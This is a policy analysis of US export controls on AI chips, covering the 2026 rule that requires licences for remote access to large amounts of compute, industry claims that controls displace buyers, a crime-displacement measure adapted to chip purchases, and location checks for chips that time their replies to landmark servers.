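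These reports will give BIS a partial but fairly detailed registry for five countries. They should show how many chips American companies receive in Malaysia each month. But the listed contents don't include serial numbers, so BIS could not use the reports to identify a chip that turned up elsewhere.

Next the server maker has to consider who will use the chips. It needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP, or 758 of the 2,000 H100s. This rule applies to all data centres outside the United States, including, as WilmerHale points out, those run by American companies. National Law Review interprets the rule as not covering compute rented from a data centre inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips.

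Under the export rules, a server maker "knows" of a forbidden use if it is aware that one is highly probable, and it can't protect itself by not asking. The know-your-customer checks it collects from an operator must cover whether residents or companies of restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the operator's customers. If the operator won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the server maker knew of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator that has signed a confidentiality agreement with a client may therefore have to disclose information about that client or go without its next delivery.

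The supplier must look beyond the operator's direct customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the requirement also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them or provides models to one. Without this rule, a Chinese developer could avoid the requirement by hiring a Singaporean contractor to do the training. But "providing models" could describe an ordinary software business with one Chinese client, and a server maker three companies away is unlikely to spot that client.

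According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers that ship without a licence must notify the recipient that it will need one if it later provides restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP. An operator that was already above that threshold on 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue.

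### How the 12 million adds up

The threshold applies to all of a data centre's restricted customers combined, so ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would put the operator over it, although none could train a large model on its own.

The rule also covers "linked data centres", meaning sites networked so that they can pool their work. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that operators can't avoid the rule by splitting capacity across sites. That is true for a pooled system, but one company can still split its rentals among several unconnected operators.

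As the law firms describe it, the calculation doesn't include time. A company that rents 800 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold but uses only 19,200 chip-hours. A company that rents 700 for two years stays below it and uses over 12 million, more than enough for the 10²⁵-operation run. TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, but the size of a training run also depends on how long they run.

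BIS has a second test that does not depend on the 12 million TPP threshold. A 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. BIS now interprets this to include cases where such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, it provides only 9.5 million TPP, but the company is its main user, so on BIS's reading the chips needed a licence under the 2023 rule. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could fail the new 12 million TPP test by renting 758 to the same company, which is less than 1% of its capacity.

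### Recommender systems and the United Arab Emirates

Accounts of the rule differ on two points that matter to large buyers. One is the exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. An operator can provide a restricted company with unlimited compute for these systems only, as long as someone files a report with BIS.

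The definition, as WilmerHale quotes it, covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. WilmerHale and Greenberg Traurig both say that a system which generates new content does not qualify. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says that systems which incorporate generative models are excluded too. The difference would matter for a shop that uses a language model internally to understand product descriptions but shows customers only a ranked list. The quoted definition seems to cover that tool, since its whole purpose is to rank, but a cautious operator would ask BIS first. Enforcement looks harder than interpretation, because the same accelerators can rank videos and later train a chatbot, and a report filed beforehand won't reveal the change.

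The other difference concerns the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight lists it as a sixth destination with a new licence requirement, while Greenberg Traurig says it keeps separate treatment under an earlier rule. That rule explains most of the disagreement. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the country into a more favoured group, which would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips. But the agency kept the requirement for every recipient not on an approved list, as Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) confirms. An unlisted Emirati buyer therefore needed a licence in August and still needs one in December.

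The list includes government agencies and eight American companies, such as Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). The Emirati company G42 and its cloud business Core42 are on it for 270 days, after which they must become American companies or apply to stay. Being on the list removes only the need for a destination licence. Since the data-centre control applies worldwide and has no licence exceptions, G42 would still need permission to provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP.

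### Comparing the lines

The B300, the processor in Nvidia's GB300 systems, has a TPP of 54,000, according to National Law Review, or about 3.4 times the H100's. The table converts each threshold into numbers of both chips. Its last column shows how long H100s with that much total TPP would take to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, at 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed.

| Threshold | Million TPP | H100s | B300s | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
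|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule: licence | 12 | 758 | 223 | 386 days |
| Diffusion Rule: yearly exemption | 26.9 | 1,700 | 500 | 172 days |
| March draft: end of light review | 54 | 3,400 | 1,000 | 86 days |
| Diffusion Rule: country cap | 790 | 50,000 | 14,600 | 6 days |
| March draft: government terms | 10,800 | 682,000 | 200,000 | 10 hours |

For the current rule the calculation runs as follows. Dividing TPP by the bit length gives operations per second:

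12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ per second at peak

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ per second in practice

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 386 days

Training at 8 bits would halve this to about 193 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the 2023 executive order required a report, would take ten times as long in either format. Under the rule, a restricted company could therefore train a 10²⁵-operation model in one data centre without permission, but only slowly. By the time a year-long run finished, competitors would have newer chips and better methods.

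WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and expects more companies to reach it than would have reached the Diffusion Rule's exemption. The two are not quite comparable, because the 2025 exemption counted all the chips a company received in a year, while the current threshold counts only compute for restricted companies. A data centre with no such customers counts as zero however large it is. Still, 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, is small for a data centre. That many H100s draw between 0.5 and 1.1 megawatts on the assumptions used earlier for Malaysia's power readings, and in May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at sites above 10 megawatts.

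A threshold of 54 million TPP would spare operators many applications, but a restricted company could finish the same run in under three months. At 1.2 million, the run would take more than ten years, but operators would have to apply for permission for as few as ten servers' worth of chips, and officials would spend their time on tenants who could not plausibly train anything large. A low threshold also makes splitting a purchase more work, because the buyer needs more suppliers to collect the same amount.

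However, lowering the threshold adds less diligence work than one might expect. An operator already has to ask every customer about its ownership, because it otherwise can't show that the total is below 12 million or any other number. The extra work falls mainly on operators that have restricted customers and on the officials who read their applications.

### Why a fixed line ages

If BIS leaves the threshold at 12 million for several years, buyers will need fewer chips to reach it as chips get faster. It took 758 H100s but takes only 223 B300s, and four of Nvidia's current 72-chip racks already exceed it. An amount of computing power that once indicated a serious AI company will become an ordinary purchase for a bank or a film studio.

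If AI chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the maximum possible number of orders above 1,700 H100-equivalents would rise from 19,400 in 2026 to about 121,000 in 2028. An agency with a fixed staff would have to examine each order less carefully or raise the threshold.

Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the line, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a job that now takes 12 million TPP 386 days would take it 48 days after three years. To keep that job at 386 days, BIS would have to lower the line to 1.5 million TPP, which by then might be a couple of dozen chips.

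BIS gives several reasons for a single threshold, and over time those reasons will justify different thresholds. Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS justifies the rule by the danger that advanced compute will speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset military balances. A model that can help design a weapon is dangerous however good other people's models are, so to prevent that danger the threshold should fall as better algorithms reduce the compute such a model needs. A military balance depends on relative capability, so if American developers have ten times as much compute in three years, a threshold several times higher could preserve the same lead.

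The unit also becomes outdated as chip designs change. According to Nvidia's specifications, the B300's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more for running models than for training them. At 8 bits, it is about as fast as the older B200, which has a TPP of 36,000. A company that trains at 8 bits on 223 B300s therefore gets roughly the speed of 500 H100s but is counted as having 758.

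Officials revise thresholds when they have a reason. In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) switched to case-by-case review for sales to China of chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, so the agency seems to have set the limits to fit existing products. The same rule capped the volume of each product sold to China at 50% of its US sales. Such a cap rises and falls with the market, so it doesn't need yearly revision. BIS could define the 12 million threshold in a similar way, perhaps as a share of the compute sold worldwide in the previous year, although it would first need a reliable count of that compute. A share of sales would also track only the market and would not account for better algorithms.

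### Whether BIS may license rented compute

BIS takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS used to advise that renting access to chips fell outside the rules because it involves no shipment. Legal 500 traces that advice to a 2009 opinion, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014.

BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 statute to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' remote use of AI chips and other technology through cloud services. The bill has some support in both parties, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed new legislation for this power, and considers it unclear whether the agency can impose every part of the rule without it.

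Most of the rule is written as a condition on hardware, and here BIS appears to have a reasonable case. A supplier needs a licence to ship chips that it knows will be put to a forbidden use, and export law has long restricted goods according to how the recipient will use them. BIS treats a later change of use as a transfer within the country, even if the machine has not moved, and the export regulations already define such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user.

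The case is weaker for services that were already running on 19 November. If an operator lawfully imported its chips in 2024 and still rents them to the same Chinese company, nothing new has been exported and the use hasn't changed. The operator must still obtain a licence within 90 days, and WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

BIS responds in the preamble to its new rule that "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered a restricted company that was a data centre's main remote user, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. But in May 2025 it warned that training models for Chinese companies on rented compute was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, as Mondaq summarised at the time. It would have been strange to call this only a warning sign if BIS already considered it illegal without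 a licence whenever the Chinese company was the main user.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this for the future, but it lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Until a court or Congress decides, operators that need regular deliveries of American chips have a strong reason to comply whatever they think of BIS's authority, because their suppliers can't ship without the customer checks. An operator that already has all the chips it wants, or that can buy more from Huawei, has much less to lose by waiting for a decision.

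## The case that controls move buyers elsewhere

The option of buying from someone else is also the chip industry's main argument against limits on quantity. The industry pressed it hardest in early 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was about to cap how many chips dozens of countries could import. Critics of such controls make three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- Controls fail, because buyers get their compute anyway.
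- Controls backfire, because money and engineering effort go to rival chipmakers.
- Controls blind the regulator, because purchases leave the channels it can see.

### Whether buyers get their compute anyway

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) predicted in its comments to BIS on the Diffusion Rule that the caps would push foreign customers to other suppliers, even ones with less advanced and less secure systems. The association's members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue. It pointed to Alibaba, which was promoting its cloud services abroad, and to Huawei, which had announced a data centre in Egypt and an Arabic language model. Its president, John Neuffer, had warned in January of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors", as Mobile World Live's *SIA chief slates latest US AI chip curbs* reports.

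The association also expected the caps to make companies apply early and ask for more chips than they needed, because they would be competing for a fixed national allotment. Some would do this to shut out competitors, and a single large cloud company could use up a whole country's allotment. Many of the buyers who then had to look elsewhere would be small companies that gave no cause for concern.

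The caps were also the same for countries with very different populations. The association gives the example of India and Luxembourg. A cap of 50,000 H100s each allowed about one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 14 in Luxembourg. Indian companies would soon have needed another source, possibly a data centre in Luxembourg.

Nvidia also argued, in its January 2025 statement on the rule, that the controls would do nothing for security because they would cover technology already available in ordinary gaming PCs. This objection is fair for controls on small quantities, but a company training a frontier model can't replace 50,000 networked accelerators with gaming PCs.

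The Semiconductor Industry Association asked the government for a verifiable assessment of whether foreign products are comparable in quality and available in large enough quantities to make a control ineffective. That would be a good test of the association's own claim, but its comments don't include such an assessment. Alibaba's and Huawei's announcements show that rivals were looking for customers, but not that they could have supplied a country that wanted another 100,000 H100s.

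### Whether rivals gain

The claim that controls will backfire is mostly about later years. In their *Letter to Sec. Lutnick re Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, members of Congress argue that countries without access to American chips would turn to competitors, China would fill the gap, and American chipmakers would lose revenue that pays for their next generation of chips.

Suppose a US cap stops an Indian cloud company from buying 20,000 Nvidia chips, so it buys Huawei's instead. Huawei can spend the revenue on its next design. The company's engineers rewrite their software for Huawei's hardware and report the faults they find. Switching is then easier for the next Indian company, because there is already software that works and people who know how to use it. If Washington later lifts the cap, the first company may stay with Huawei to avoid rewriting its software again. On this account, a control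 could work well for two years and still leave the United States worse off after ten.

The letter compares this to the loss of American leadership in 5G networks. The comparison is loose because no American company made a full range of 5G network equipment to begin with, whereas Nvidia dominates its market. The 5G case illustrates how a Chinese supplier can fill a gap in the market, but it doesn't show how an export cap would create that gap.

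How much revenue Nvidia loses depends on whether it has chips to spare. When packaging and memory limit output, as they did in 2025, another customer will probably take the chips that India can't buy. Huawei gains a customer either way, if it has chips to sell.

Customers might also react to a control that never applies to them. The Semiconductor Industry Association feared that the Diffusion Rule would make the United States look like an unreliable supplier, and Nvidia claimed, 120 days before anyone had to comply, that the rule was already harming US interests. A cautious buyer might well have started testing other chips then, and withdrawing the rule would not necessarily have stopped the tests. Neither statement gives figures, and both come from sellers with money at stake.

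### Whether the regulator sees less

The industry's documents only hint at the third claim, but they contain useful evidence for it. The Semiconductor Industry Association explains that a server maker usually knows the end user, even when it sells through a distributor, because to supply the right equipment it has to understand what the customer will run, how the machines will connect and how much power they will use. A buyer who gets second-hand servers from a broker gives those details to the broker, if to anyone, and the broker has no wish to pass them on.

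The CCIA (2025), a trade association of computer and communications companies, objected that the Diffusion Rule would limit American companies' ability to deploy advanced chips in data centres abroad. If local or Chinese operators built those data centres instead, BIS would probably learn less about them, because it has more leverage over an American company than over a foreign company with no American suppliers.

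The Semiconductor Industry Association also notes that companies can use compute without having the hardware, in ways that chipmakers can't control. A rule that covered only sales would push buyers towards these arrangements, so the November 2026 rule tries to cover them too.

Which of the three claims holds depends largely on where a blocked buyer goes.

| What the buyer does | Compute obtained | Gain for a rival chipmaker | What sellers' records show |
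|---|---|---|---|
| Buys smuggled Nvidia chips | Same chips, at a markup | None directly | The wrong owner or place |
| Rents Nvidia chips abroad | Same chips, used over a network | None directly | The owner but not the tenant |
| Buys Huawei chips | Different chips, with new software | Revenue and users | Nothing in US records |
| Goes without | None | None | Nothing to record |

Smuggling and overseas rental are good evidence that buyers are getting around a control. They are also evidence against the claim that controls backfire by moving buyers to other suppliers, at least in the short run, because these buyers still use American chips and write software for them. A critic who cites both smuggling and Huawei's growth needs to say how many buyers still get American chips and how many switch to Huawei.

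The last row is easy to forget because a purchase that never happened leaves no chips to photograph or seize. Criminologists have tried for decades to count such cases.

### What happens when police block a crime

Critics of crime prevention have long argued that if a city protects one street, criminals will move to the next. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tested this with evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to reform the offender. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 allowed a check for displacement or for diffusion of benefits, in which a measure also reduces crime it did not target. These contained 574 separate checks. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%.

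*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette 2009), a guide for police, breaks down 572 of the checks by type. The second column below lists a possible counterpart in the chip market for each type.

| What changes | Chip-market counterpart | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Delivery in another country | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | Renting instead of buying | 140 | 26% | 16% |
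| Target | Another seller or product | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | Split orders, front companies | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | Ordering before a deadline | 31 | 36% | 16% |

These percentages measure how often checks found signs of displacement, not how much crime moved. A figure of 26% means that about one check in four found signs that some crime had moved, which could have been 5% of the crime or all of it. Guerette and Bowers had only 13 studies that allowed them to compare the amount of crime that moved to other places with the amount prevented. On average, the measures prevented more crime than they displaced, so they were still worthwhile.

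An offender has to find the new opportunity, learn how to use it and accept unfamiliar risks, and for many the crime is no longer worth the trouble. Guerette gives the example of Sweden, where new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other crimes. Those procedures resemble a know-your-customer check more closely than most of his examples do. Even determined offenders need time to adapt, and they commit fewer crimes in the meantime. A delay of six months would matter to an AI developer whose competitors release a new model every few months.

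Reviews of policing reached similar conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, call displacement "far from inevitable" and diffusion of benefits more likely. *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, a review of 43 studies, found that displacement was uncommon in larger areas too. One exception is Operation Impact in Newark, New Jersey, which *When Crime Moves* revisits. An earlier evaluation had found that crime there shifted significantly in both place and time.

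The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, many of the evaluations behind Guerette and Bowers's figures had designs too weak for confident conclusions, and the reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement. Guerette adds that researchers can miss displacement when offenders move to places with no available data or turn to crimes that victims rarely report. Researchers could similarly miss a buyer who switches to unrecorded chips.

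Most evaluations also covered less than two years, which is too short to test the claim that controls backfire. A rival chipmaker may need longer than that to turn new revenue into a better product.

Chip buyers also differ from shoplifters. A shoplifter may stop when the local supermarket adds guards, but a company that has raised money to train a model can hire a professional broker to find another route. The research is therefore a good reason not to assume that every blocked purchase is made elsewhere, but it is of little use for estimating how many are.

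Diffusion of benefits could happen in the chip market too. A distributor unsure how far a rule reaches might stop selling to anyone whose identity it can't confirm, even in countries where the order needs no licence. The regulator would count this as a benefit, the industry would call it a lost sale to a customer who may have been harmless, and both could be right.

### How to measure the displacement rate

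The displacement rate is the share of the activity stopped in the controlled channel that reappears elsewhere:

displacement rate = activity that reappears elsewhere ÷ activity stopped in the controlled channel

It is hard to know how much buying the control prevented. World sales of AI compute are growing so fast that a controlled country's purchases can rise even when the control works, because they would have risen more without it.

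Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, developed a measure for this problem, the weighted displacement quotient. It uses three areas: one where police act, a nearby one to which crime might move, and a comparison area that shows what would have happened anyway. In the notation of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, the formula is:

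WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

For chips, R is the number of purchases in the controlled channel, D is the number in the channel buyers might move to, and C is the number in a comparison market the rule does not affect. The small letters b and a mean before and after the rule. Dividing by C removes growth common to all three.

Here is an invented example, in H100-equivalents per year:

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
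|---|---|---|
| Controlled channel (R) | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Alternative channel (D) | 50,000 | 160,000 |
| Comparison market (C) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

The rule appears to have reduced controlled purchases even though they rose by half, because the comparison market doubled. Without the rule, controlled purchases would presumably have doubled too, to 400,000, and purchases in the alternative channel would have reached 100,000. The rule therefore stopped 100,000 controlled purchases, and 60,000 of them reappeared in the alternative channel. The quotient gives the same answer.

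Top of the fraction: 160,000/2,000,000 − 50,000/1,000,000 = 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03

Bottom of the fraction: 300,000/2,000,000 − 200,000/1,000,000 = 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05

WDQ = 0.03 ÷ −0.05 = −0.6

The numerator measures how much the alternative channel grew relative to the comparison market, and the denominator measures how much the controlled channel shrank. If the comparison market is sound, the ratio equals the negative of the displacement rate, which is 60% here.

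The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* explains the other values. A value between 0 and −1 means that some activity has moved but the control has still achieved a net reduction. A value below −1 means that displacement has wiped out the gain. A positive value means that the alternative channel has shrunk as well, which is called diffusion of benefits.

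Bowers and Johnson insist that researchers can attribute displacement to a measure only if activity fell where the measure applied. If the denominator is positive, the controlled channel has outgrown the comparison market and there is nothing to displace. The quotient can still be calculated, however, and if the alternative channel has grown too, it will be positive and look like diffusion. The quotient is also unreliable when the denominator is very small. If the controlled share falls only from 0.200 to 0.199 while the alternative share rises by 0.005 for some unrelated reason, the quotient is −5.

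Chips add a difficulty that burglary doesn't have, because scarce chips that one country can't buy go to another. Suppose the 60,000 displaced purchases above were of Huawei chips, and Nvidia sold the comparison market the 100,000 chips it could no longer sell in the controlled channel. The comparison market would then total 2,100,000 chips, and the quotient would be −0.46 instead of −0.6. A researcher would underestimate displacement by almost a quarter because the control had also increased sales in the comparison market.

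It also matters which alternative channel is checked for moved purchases. Guerette advises police to pick an area that offenders could plausibly move to and to keep its size in proportion, since crime that has moved is hard to detect in the total for a large area. World sales for 2026 are estimated at 33 million H100-equivalents. An extra 60,000 would be less than 0.2% of that, far too little to notice, but it might be obvious in the data-centre imports of a single neighbouring country.

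But smugglers don't report their sales, so researchers have no equivalent of the crime records that police keep for the next street. A low estimate may only mean that the displaced purchases are well hidden. Researchers need evidence from outside the official record, such as black-market prices or another country's import statistics.

### One result, two verdicts

The quotient measures how much the displaced buyers obtained, but not how useful it was to them. A displaced buyer may have unfamiliar software, unreliable supplies, no support from the manufacturer, and machines spread across several sites.

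In the invented example, suppose each displaced H100-equivalent is half as useful as one bought in the controlled channel. The 60,000 that reappear then do the work of 30,000, so effective compute falls by 100,000 − 30,000 = 70,000. More generally:

fall in effective compute = purchases stopped × (1 − displacement rate × relative usefulness)

The rule has reduced these buyers' compute, and the reduction is 70% of what it would have been with no displacement. But officials now know less about who holds compute, because 60,000 purchases have become unrecorded. If officials never saw the alternative channel, they would have had records of 400,000 out of 500,000 purchases (80%) without the rule, and they have records of 300,000 out of 460,000 (65%) with it.

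The table varies the two assumptions, again for 100,000 purchases stopped, and assumes that all displaced purchases go unrecorded.

| Displacement rate | Relative usefulness | Fall in effective compute | Purchases that leave the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 95,000 | 10,000 |
| 60% | 50% | 70,000 | 60,000 |
| 60% | 90% | 46,000 | 60,000 |
| 90% | 90% | 19,000 | 90,000 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 100,000 |

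A second rule, requiring overseas data centres to report their tenants, could recover some of the lost records. If half of the displaced purchases in the second row were rentals from those data centres, only 30,000 purchases would leave the record. Effective compute would still fall by as much as it would without the rule.

By the same formula, a control fails completely as a limit on compute only if the displacement rate multiplied by relative usefulness reaches 1. Even if every blocked purchase reappeared, the control would still halve the buyers' effective compute if the replacements were half as useful. To backfire on these buyers, leaving them with more effective compute than they would have had without the control, the product would have to exceed 1. That is hard to imagine in the first year. But if revenue from displaced buyers helps a rival improve its chips until usefulness rises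 from 50% to 90%, the annual fall shrinks from 70,000 to 46,000. The rival can also then sell its improved chips to customers the control never affected, which this calculation leaves out.

### When to expect high displacement

According to Guerette, whether crime moves depends largely on how motivated the offenders are, how familiar they are with other places and methods, and whether other opportunities are close by. He warns that researchers have hardly tested this. Applied to chips, these predictions suggest four conditions under which a control should move a large share of purchases.

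Buyers turn first to close substitutes because they give up little by switching. A company can run its existing software on rented Nvidia chips but needs new software for Huawei's. If buyers prefer what they know, as Guerette's offenders do, they should respond to a control first by renting Nvidia chips or buying smuggled ones, and later by switching to Huawei. Researchers could check this by comparing when rental, smuggling and Huawei's sales each began to grow.

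Displacement also increases when chips are easy to transport. An H100 is small enough to hide in an ordinary shipment, and a rented chip doesn't have to move at all. A cluster of 100,000 chips is harder to set up elsewhere because it needs a building and a large supply of electricity. Displacement should therefore be easier for a few hundred chips than for a frontier cluster, unless the buyer can rent a cluster that already exists.

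When rules are uneven, buyers can move to countries or suppliers with looser ones. The Diffusion Rule, for example, treated Indian and British companies very differently. The threshold in the November 2026 rule applies to American chips in every foreign data centre, but not to a data centre full of Huawei chips that have no connection to US technology or suppliers.

The last condition is that buyers are determined, and it makes the displacement rate alone a poor measure of a policy. Suppose a rule stops universities from buying 50,000 chips and AI developers from buying another 50,000. The universities give up, but the developers buy 40,000 elsewhere, so the displacement rate is 40%. The government then exempts the universities, which were never the concern. The rule now blocks only the 50,000 chips the developers wanted, and the developers still buy 40,000 elsewhere. The displacement rate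 has doubled to 80%, although the developers have no more chips than before and the universities can buy again.

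## The case for monitoring chips and cloud customers after the sale

Blocked buyers probably try smuggling and renting first, and both can begin with an ordinary, fully recorded sale. For example, a Malaysian company could register 2,000 H100s and then ship them to China, or keep them and rent them to a Chinese developer. Some people who expect buyers to shift in this way conclude that governments should focus less on the order and more on what happens afterward, by checking where the chips are and requiring cloud providers to find out who is using them.

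### How a reply's travel time limits a chip's distance

Location verification is any method of establishing where a chip is after delivery. One popular method times how long a chip takes to reply to a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains this method with the help of Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

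A "landmark server" at a known location sends the chip a message, typically containing a new random number. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the new number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The server also measures how long the exchange took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond allows at most 100 km of distance:

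greatest possible distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 km

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Johor, across the strait in Malaysia. If the reply takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km of the server, so it is not in China. A reply from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, would take at least 20 milliseconds because it is about 2,000 km away.

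A slow reply proves much less because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 5 milliseconds and the server counts that as travel time, the maximum possible distance grows by 500 km. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A radio link would help the smuggler a little, since radio waves cover about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious inspector would therefore allow 150 km per millisecond of round trip, which puts the chip in Johor within 450 km of Singapore. Hainan is well outside that range.

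According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, locating a chip by how quickly it answers a server is much less precise than GPS, but it is harder to falsify and precise enough for enforcing export controls. Transformer points out that GPS signals are also too weak to get through data-centre walls. A circle of 300 km around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so one landmark server would not be enough to show which of the three countries a chip is in. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. Near the Chinese border the timing has to be tighter. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer within about a millisecond, which requires a server in or near the city.

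### Which chips can answer, and which won't

Many existing chips apparently need only new software. Transformer describes a successful demonstration on H100s that used servers from Google's cloud. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told the publication that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processor already contains the necessary key. IAPS considers a software-only scheme feasible and relatively cheap, at an estimated cost of under $1 million, plus the cost of the landmark servers. It estimated that 100 to 500 servers would be enough, at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or about the price of 100 to 500 H100s.

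Nvidia has since built something similar, an optional program that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support two older generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Ampere. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the company presented a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in.

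An optional program won't catch many smugglers, since they can leave it off. But if every exported chip must respond to checks, officials can investigate those that stop responding. Some of these chips will be broken, stored in a warehouse, or on a network that the owner has cut off from the internet. If 2% of a million monitored chips don't respond for such reasons, officials will have 20,000 false leads to sort through. They would also need a chip registry to know whom to ask.

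A more capable smuggler could try to steal a chip's key and copy it to an ordinary computer in Johor, which could then answer on time for a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key. They propose identifying the chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. The result is promising, but officials would need the method to work on millions of chips.

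The obvious alternative is to send inspectors. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a study he wrote with two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They assessed whether five kinds of verification were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed replies passed. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. Feldgoise still wants inspections to follow up leads, and he says timed replies have serious limitations. He also thinks we can't know how much smuggling either method would deter.

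Location checks catch diversion that happens after an honest first sale, which a purchase record misses. They flag a chip that responds from the wrong region or stops responding, however many brokers or front companies have handled it. They are less effective against structuring, in which a buyer splits a large order into smaller ones to avoid scrutiny. If five subsidiaries order 400 chips each and install all 2,000 in one building, the chips' response times can't show whether they are in one building or in five buildings in the same city.

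Location checks can't show who is using a chip that stays where it should be. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives the example of an accelerator in Singapore that could be running services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. The checks also lose track of buyers who switch to Huawei, which has no reason to make its chips respond to American servers.

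### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical reading by a blogger without legal training, quotes the main duties in the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted. By the same deadline, Commerce would also have to issue a rule requiring a report whenever the mechanism fails, after a reasonable time for repairs,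 to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. This second duty is important because the lack of confirmation would itself have to be reported. An earlier draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would have required a report only when a company obtained credible information that something was wrong.

The bill does not require timed replies, and periodic inspections at the approved site could also count. Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The 2025 draft also allowed an American company to certify that all the chips under its control were accounted for. Commerce may keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but doesn't have to. The committee's text would also give Commerce two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them.

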